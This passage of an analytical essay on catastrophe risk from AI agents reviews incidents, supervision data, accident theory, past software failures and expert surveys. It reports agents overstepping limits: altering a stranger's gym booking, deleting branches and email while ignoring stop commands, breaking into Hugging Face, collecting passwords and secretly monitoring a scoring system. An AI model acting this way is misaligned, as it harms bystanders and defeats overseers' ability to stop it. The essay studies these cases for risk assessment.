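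It is also unclear whether anyone is legally responsible. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked a question. If the law leaves the stranger to bear the loss, users and developers have little financial reason to prevent similar cases.

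Deleted data is a more familiar kind of accident. In one example that Anthropic published, adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Anthropic now uses such cases to tune the automatic check that blocks dangerous commands. OpenClaw users have also reported agents deleting whole codebases and emptying inboxes, according to The Indian Express. A programmer with a recent backup can repair this kind of damage quickly, but an agent that misread an equally vague request while managing a hospital's records could do much more harm.

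### How closely people supervise agents

Most agents work for a short time and then stop. In Anthropic's usage study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from just under 25 minutes three months earlier, and then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

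When agents ask for permission, people give it 93% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. This doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless, since most requests are harmless.

Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls it sampled came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. It estimated that a person was involved in at most 73% of calls, and so nobody was involved in at least 27%. The 73% is an upper limit because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. If the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible were equally common with and without a person involved, about 0.2% of all calls would be irreversible and unsupervised. At Claude's rate of MCP calls in early 2026, that would be about 2.6 million a month, or fewer if people are more likely to supervise actions they can't undo.

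Most of these would be as harmless as an ordinary email. The groups of actions in the sample that Anthropic rated riskiest included moving containers of sodium metal in laboratories and retrieving patients' medical records, though Anthropic suspects that many of the high-risk actions were tests.

The good safety record of agents therefore comes mostly from short tasks, usually with a person nearby and often in software development, where mistakes are fairly easy to find. It is strong evidence that such use seldom causes serious harm, but much weaker evidence about agents that work for days without supervision, because so few people had let them do that.

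### Why incident counts are unreliable

Dividing the number of known accidents by the number of tool calls would give a tiny figure, but it would understate the accident rate because it would leave out unreported accidents. The public heard about the gym booking because the story reached a journalist. IBTimes UK found no indication that anyone had told the person who lost the place why. Someone whose agent deletes the wrong folder will usually restore it and tell no one, and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their agents' mistakes unless the law requires a report.

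Databases that collect news stories can also describe an incident differently from other sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. Its entry on the gym, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), describes an incident in which someone "used and misused" an AI system. ASD treats the same event as an agent doing something its user did not intend. A researcher counting accidents would include the case under ASD's description but might leave it out under the OECD's.

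The gym case also led to a government notice, a database entry and many news articles, all of which go back to one ABC News report. Counting each document as a separate incident would turn one incident into several, and the additional documents are not further evidence that Andrew's account is accurate.

For attacks, even the number of victims can be uncertain. According to iAfrica, the security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda had compromised at least nine organisations, while The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike counted about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The figures may refer to different things, such as organisations and individual systems. The attackers' own records are not a reliable check, because agents exaggerate. Amazon could read what the agents on its decoys said they had achieved elsewhere but could not verify any of it.

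Small accidents are probably far more common than the databases show, and famous attacks may have hit fewer organisations than reported in headlines. These errors affect different counts, so they do not cancel out. A very large loss is harder to miss, so the size of the worst known case is more reliable than the number of cases.

### The largest recorded losses

None of the accounts of these attacks and accidents reports a death. The FBI's November alert lists healthcare among the targets but, according to IBTimes UK, names no hospital as a confirmed victim. The lack of reported deaths does not prove that nobody has died, because investigators might need years to establish whether an attack that delayed hospital treatment had caused a patient's death, and longer to establish that the attacker had used an agent.

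The largest financial losses come from fraud. WaterISAC's *FBI’s IC3 Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million. The lowest threshold for catastrophe is $1 billion in a single incident, and these complaints average about $40,000 each. They also cover AI of every kind, including programs that only write a convincing letter. The Record's *FBI* gives total losses to online fraud that year as $17.6 billion, about 20 times as much.

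The largest published figure for a single theft that depended on an agent appears to be the hundreds of thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency that Stein mentions. The break-ins of 2026 probably cost their victims more in repairs and lost business, but few of those costs are public. The break-ins certainly affected more people, with 8.2 million records stolen in the South Korean case alone.

The ConnectWise attack fell far short of the lowest threshold, a billion dollars in losses. To reach it, the 162 confirmed victims would have had to lose an average of about $6 million each, which is implausible for most customers of a backup service. If the attackers had got into all 2,250 systems, an average loss of about $440,000 would have been enough. The same kind of attack could therefore cause a billion dollars in losses if the agent were more capable or the supplier had larger customers.

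Hackers have come closer to the lowest threshold without any known help from agents. A cyberattack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million in direct losses and also hit its suppliers, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Those direct losses are about a quarter of the threshold. A global catastrophe would mean more than 800 million deaths, and no recorded incident involving deployed agents comes near that. None of these incidents caused a permanent loss of human control either, since even the agents that did most of the work in the espionage campaign waited for a person's approval before they attacked.

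## Lessons from earlier failures of automated and connected systems

Programs much simpler than AI agents have caused billion-dollar losses, though nobody has yet traced a loss that large to an agent. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether people can prevent such failures, and other writers now apply the argument to AI.

### Normal accidents

In 1979 a small fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania grew into a crisis because the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, tightly coupled systems will produce accidents like it sooner or later, however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators may not see. In a tightly coupled one, a fault in one part reaches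 the others before anyone can step in.

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) compares AI with older systems by how complex they are and how tightly their parts are coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over when a professor falls ill. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in predictable ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. The paper, which came out two months before OpenAI launched plugins, classed AI with universities because few systems then fed one model's output into another. Bianchi and colleagues expected links to other services to tighten the coupling, and thought a major accident would then be only a matter of time.

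Suppose one agent misreads a date in an email and moves a delivery in a company's calendar. A second agent sees the change and cancels the lorry, and a third sees the cancellation and refunds the customer. The second and third agents do their jobs correctly, but the company loses a sale before anyone looks at the calendar. Bianchi and colleagues suggested a screen asking the user to confirm each operation, which loosens the coupling because the chain stops until a person answers. Claude Code has since dropped that screen by default, so when its automatic check misses a dangerous command, the chain continues without a pause.

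The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (August 2026) applies Perrow's theory to the break-in at Hugging Face. Perrow wanted society to redesign or abandon technologies that were bound to fail. The essay argues that society can reasonably accept some accidents instead, because a minor one exposes weaknesses while there is still time to fix them.

The incident was certainly complex in Perrow's sense, since nobody at OpenAI had planned for a service that installs software to become a message board. It fits his idea of tight coupling much less well, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack, which gave staff plenty of time to stop the test.

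That makes the incident look more like the disasters that Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that people wrongly remember Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as freak accidents, when somebody had known about the hazard and the organisation had not acted. Perrow himself blamed some disasters on bad management rather than calling them normal, as Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. In one of the cases Kroll, Smart and colleagues describe, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence for using it on the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Anthropic made a similar assumption, with far milder results, when it used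 mostly chats to train Claude 4 to behave well and then gave it access to email.

Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from future AI. But if they are right about organisations, large accidents involving AI agents are likely even when there are plenty of warning signs in the technology.

### How aircraft carriers avoid accidents

On a busy aircraft carrier, jets take off and land on one short runway while crews refuel others with their engines running, close to live bombs. Half the deck crew may be new to aircraft, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that these conditions rarely led to serious accidents, although Perrow's theory suggests that they should. They attributed this partly to constant retraining and partly to an unusual rule. Even the lowest-ranked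 sailor on deck must halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior, and is not punished for being wrong.

Researchers called such bodies high-reliability organisations, and counted air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid among them. Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that wherever AI can do great harm, the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation. OpenAI's staff did the opposite when they let the test continue after the alert. AISI's staff came closer to Dietterich's standard by stopping their tests within an hour.

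Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think both the normal accidents school and the high reliability school are wrong about coupling. Perrow, of the first school, classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed, which would make the theory circular. The second school credited culture for safety that often came from good design. For example, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into separate sectors and kept wide gaps between aircraft, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake.

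I find this the most useful of the three positions for thinking about agents, because developers choose how tightly to couple them. For example, they can loosen the coupling by delaying large payments by an hour. Leveson and colleagues concede that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which is why a company in a hurry may not choose them.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) tries to reconcile the two schools by supposing that an organisation starts out reliable and gradually becomes less so, until an unlikely event causes a normal accident. Claude Code's users automatically approve more of its actions as they gain experience, which could be the start of such a decline or just a sensible response to an agent that works.

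The bigger difficulty is that anybody with a laptop can run an agent, so the people who run them can't all be trained the way a navy trains everyone who works on a flight deck. A safety culture at Anthropic or OpenAI will not extend to the people who use ARTEX.

### A worm and a trading program

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to measure the size of the early internet. It copied itself from computer to computer, and a bug made it produce so many copies that the machines slowed to a halt. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists four ways it spread: using flaws in a mail program, using flaws in a directory of users, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let computers on a local network accept connections from each other without a password.

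The first reports came at nine on a Wednesday evening, and by early Thursday morning the worm was in thousands of computers. Many sites disconnected from the network. University researchers analyzed the program and had posted patches for both flaws by late Thursday, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased them or stayed hidden for weeks.

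The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, came from assuming that every site was hit as badly as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated that it infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Even $10 million is a hundredth of the lowest threshold for catastrophe.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to the *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* (2010), from the head of the US futures regulator, the investor gave the whole order to a program set to make up 9% of all trading, with no minimum price or time.

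Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If fast-trading firms pass the same futures contracts back and forth until volume doubles from 10,000 a minute to 20,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume doubles its sales from 900 to 1,800, though no new buyers have arrived. In the flash crash of May 2010, other programs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, and the market briefly lost $1 trillion in value (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*).

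After a 13-minute slide, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the futures began to rise. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that more than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from their values moments before. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades, which according to the SEC were in 286 securities, and the main indices closed about 3% down. Most of the trillion-dollar fall soon reversed, so it would be misleading to call it a trillion-dollar loss.

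Stein's imagined bank run would be just as fast but harder to undo. An exchange can pause its own market and cancel its own trades, but no single body could reverse the transfers once agents had moved deposits to banks in a dozen countries.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 to damage Ukraine. The malware entered networks through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. One of its two main methods of spreading used a Windows flaw that already had a patch. *NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2024) explains that the other collected passwords from an infected machine and used them to log in to more machines, including patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all of its computers could therefore still lose them because of the few it had missed.

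The *NotPetya/ExPetr Cyberattack Case Study* reports that the shipping company Maersk lost 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in the attack, and spent ten days and about $300 million recovering. Maersk had kept around 150 copies of the servers that control who may log in to its network. TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) quotes Wired's explanation that these servers constantly copied each other's data, so that any one could replace the rest. Losing all 150 would have been extremely unlikely if they had failed independently, but NotPetya hit them all at once, so the copies gave almost no protection.

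One copy survived, in an office in Ghana that was cut off from the network at the time. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data and nobody there had a British visa, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to London. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) recounts this from the same Wired article.

The damage also spread to companies whose own computers still worked. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (*Pirates without Borders*, 2020) found that disruption to the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and that customers with few other suppliers lost the most. This is better evidence for the premise about dependence than anything AI agents have done so far.

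A faulty update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. The security company had sent the update to its customers' Windows computers. Its software runs so deep inside Windows that when it failed, the whole machine crashed, and many crashed again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but that helped only the machines that had not yet installed it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand, which took days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion.

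A company that runs its model in its own data centres could restore an earlier version much faster, but it could not recover the data agents had deleted or the money they had paid out in those 78 minutes.

### What recovery depended on

A billion-dollar accident is therefore quite plausible with agents no more capable than today's. The CrowdStrike outage required only an update with deep access to millions of machines and a mistake that nobody caught before release, not malice or software with aims of its own. Some agents already have comparable access. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a coding tool at Amazon that deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* dismisses the idea of agents with motives of their own but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being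 autonomous.

The same record is evidence against a catastrophe that meets the higher thresholds. People contained all four failures and repaired most of the damage within hours or weeks. The worst cost about $10 billion, less than 0.01% of annual world output. A failure a hundred times as expensive would be a severe economic shock, but far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

Recovery was partly luck, though. Maersk's recovery depended on one office in Ghana, and the internet's recovery in 1988 depended on Morris not having written a more destructive program. We also can't tell from four cases how the worst possible case would end, particularly if hospitals and power companies come to rely on the same few models. I think the record is good evidence that societies usually recover from software failures, but it gives little reason to believe they always will.

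### Faults that respond to repairs

The analogy between the Morris worm and agents is weakest when it comes to repair. The worm used the same four methods on its second day as on its first, so a computer stayed clean if its owner had blocked them. An agent that finds one route closed can look for another. Defenders who can close one route every two days would easily keep up with an agent that finds a new one each week. But if the agent finds one a day, five will be open after ten days, and the number will keep growing.

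Shutting down individual AI agents achieves little if others can pick up their notes. When OpenAI rebuilt its software service and wiped the agents' message board, the agents had a new one by the day after tests resumed. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* explains that each agent stopped when it had used up its allowance of text, but its notes remained for others, so the group could carry on as its members came and went. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* adds that some agents set hidden tripwires to observe the supposed scoring system, although they expected this might end their own runs.

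But the staff who wiped the board didn't know what agents were using it for, so the agents did not have to defeat anyone trying to stop them. Once OpenAI and AISI understood what was happening, they cut the agents off, and neither has reported that agents found a way back. Human hackers also change their methods when defenders respond, and companies regularly recover from their attacks.

Disconnecting an agent closes all its routes at once, no matter how quickly it finds new ones. But the means of disconnecting it must not depend on the agent. The five-second trading pause in 2010 worked because the exchange imposed it on every program. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who sent stop commands from her phone while an agent deleted her email. The agent kept deleting until she shut down the process herself.

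She could do that because she knew where the agent was running. If an agent had copied itself to computers in many countries, thousands of owners would have to find and disconnect their own machines. In 1988, the sites that disconnected their machines also cut themselves off from the messages explaining how to remove the worm.

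## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

No software failure has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Researchers have instead asked AI specialists, experienced forecasters and, recently, AI models for forecasts. None of these surveys included a question about how much difference access to tools makes. None gives a probability for a thirty-year period either, so any figure for 2053 has to come from estimates for 2050 and 2100.

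### AI researchers in 2023

The largest survey took place in autumn 2023, about six months after the plugin launch. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part. Each participant saw at most one of three versions of a set of questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

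| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The median in the second row, for extinction through loss of control of AI, is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Describing how the disaster would come about may have made it easier to imagine.

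Adding a deadline of 100 years made almost no difference to the answers, perhaps because people assumed that anything this bad would happen within a century. We can therefore learn very little from the answers about how the risk is spread over time.

Grace and colleagues asked one question about the next thirty years, but it was about how much concern a scenario deserves. Of 1,345 respondents, 73% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Someone could give that answer because the event seems likely or because it would be terrible.

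The researchers also asked which traits the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have. Of eleven traits, taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Less than three years after the survey, OpenAI's agents were collecting passwords and administrator rights, which is at least a minor form of gaining power.

Individual experts disagree much more than the medians suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Its own survey found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave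 a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, but a quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

### Experts against superforecasters

Researchers who build AI may not be good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were experts in the risks, and others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. *The Extinction Tournament* defines "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

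The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor quote these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for being persuasive. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

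The institute's later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared answers to 38 short-term questions with what had happened by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their records so far give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%.

Both figures use a very strict definition of extinction, and RAND found that killing almost everyone is hard. Grace and colleagues used a broader question, which also covered a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

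### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a panel of 339 experts, though not all of them answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, summarises responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about AI disasters, collected from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The first question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which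 implies a probability of roughly 31% by that year for the experts.

The required number of deaths is almost the same as in the Californian statute, but the required financial damage is a hundred times as high. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which agents with tools could cause. But they also considered military systems and transport accidents. An accident involving a self-driving vehicle would count if it killed enough people, so the 62% can't be read as a forecast about language models with tools.

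The panel gave far lower odds for a global catastrophe caused by AI. The forecasters considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The table gives the experts' medians, with the newest forecast by AI models underneath.

| Forecast of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
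|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Some of the experts who gave the lowest figures expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity. Their estimates already include the benefit of future safety measures, so they don't show that those measures are unnecessary.

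### After the summer of 2026

The panel answered weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's next round of questions, which was about AI's benefits and so doesn't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind about the danger.

The forecasts in the last row of the table were made after the incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that collects predictions from four leading models and takes the median. On 10 September, the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6% is three times the human experts' 2%, but the two figures come from different forecasters as well as different dates, so the difference may have nothing to do with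 the incidents. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (October 2026) gives the models' figure for 2050 as less than 5%.

AI models now forecast well enough that asking them to estimate this risk is a reasonable experiment. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to unusual ones. The models have also presumably read many human estimates of this risk, so they are a poor independent check on those estimates.

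Individuals have given much higher figures since the incidents. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger knows the technology well, but this is one person's judgement. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models. Someone could hold this view about policy while thinking a catastrophe unlikely.

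### How much the question matters

The highest survey figures for 2030 come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The response rate, which could be tracked for only some of the invitations, was 20%.

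Each expert estimated how severe the harm from particular AI risks would be over the next five years if governments and companies took no additional precautions. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. For dangerous capabilities, which include deception, hacking and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%, or 12% with practical, affordable precautions.

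That 21.5% is about 70 times the 0.3% that the 2026 panel gave for a global catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap comes from the threshold, since the panel's was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times the million deaths in Saeri's survey. But the threshold can't explain all of it, because the panel's answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Saeri's experts gave a higher figure to a single category of risk, with a death toll 20,000 times as large, although they could also count damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI, and each expert rated only risks in their own field.

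The choice of respondents can matter even more. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly reworded version of the first question in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who attend an event on AI and extinction have usually thought about the subject, but many of them came because they were already worried about it.

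Wording alone can change survey answers enormously. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated AI's existential risk after seeing the odds of various unlikely events. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who hadn't seen such examples. The 2023 researchers had more quantitative training, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but wording affected their answers too. They expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not every *occupation* until 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, these dates seem inconsistent.

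### Predictions about AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be compared with events much sooner, and several well-known ones have been too slow. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in 2025. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected to wait 27 years for AI that could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey.

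By 2025 experts had moved their forecasts earlier, but not by enough. Aigazine reports that the institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. In spring 2026, the panel's median prediction was that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

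A single surprise proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. People also tend to remember the predictions that AI exceeded more than those it fell short of. The tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the wider set of 38 questions. Still, these errors are all in the same direction, so the panel's dates for general AI may also be too late.

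The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for general AI, defined as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, expected it in 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The heads of AI laboratories expect general AI much sooner, though they define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, and his fellow founder Demis Hassabis expects general AI within two to three years.

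These dates can inform a forecast of catastrophe but can't replace one. Someone who agrees with Legg should use the experts' figures for rapid progress, which put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 5% instead of 1%. Faster progress would therefore raise the experts' estimate about fivefold, but they still wouldn't be predicting that catastrophe is likely. The public is more pessimistic about AI's general effect on the United States (42% expect it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts), but that is a measure of concern, not risk.

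### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from records of thousands of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid ending civilisation without ever having observed it, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know from physics how an asteroid's size relates to the damage. There is no comparable theory for AI. Even estimates that multiply the chances of separate premises, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's does, need someone to judge each premise, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the result is a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

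Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record does not show that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. They imagine two forecasters, each with their own set of questions. The first knows the true probability of every event. The second does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score. With another method, it would take about a trillion.

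This calculation is less damaging than it looks. It mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones and gives the forecasters different questions, so luck hides the difference in skill. If both forecasters answered the same 1,000 questions about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, the first would score better more than nine times in ten. Such a test is practical because AI models can answer thousands of questions. It couldn't show whether someone who is good at predicting dam failures or plane crashes is also good at predicting the end of humanity, and this part of the objection seems to me unanswered.

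Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages them to round small risks up. These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI will improve, so they may underestimate the danger too.

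The best-known reply is *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* by Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus. She argues that probabilities are useful alongside scenarios and other ways of thinking about the future because they let people see who has been right about AI. Nobody can check a warning that AI poses a "serious" threat, but the FBI's next annual figures will show how accurate a forecast by the institute's panel was. The panel predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid.

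Harford likewise thinks that smaller, observable losses might tell us something about larger ones. They may not tell us much. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would reflect today's technology, not the systems people are worried about.

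The two sides disagree less about smaller disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, saying that the estimates were no more rigorous than two years earlier. But they limit their objection to existential risk, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel, which he considers extremely valuable. Most of their criticism therefore doesn't apply to the forecast of a 62% chance of a deadly or very expensive event by 2050, since accidents of that size have happened with other technologies.

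The case for spending heavily to prevent extinction depends on how small the true risk might be. With about 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% means 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3% means 240 million. A government that believed either figure would have reason to spend a great deal on prevention. If the risk were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, far fewer than die on the world's roads every year. No forecaster's record can yet rule out a risk that low.

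## What would have to happen within thirty years

Two people can agree about most of what AI agents can do and still give probabilities of catastrophe hundreds of times apart, because they disagree about two or three steps on the way. For agents with tools to cause a catastrophe by the mid-2050s, five conditions would all have to hold:

1. Agents can carry out long projects that are hostile, or that run on after their owners would want them to stop.
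2. They have standing access to systems that matter, so that nobody has to approve each use.
3. Something sets them going, whether misalignment, a malicious user or a cascade of individually reasonable actions.
4. People fail to notice them or stop them in time.
5. The damage passes the threshold in question, from a billion-dollar event up to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

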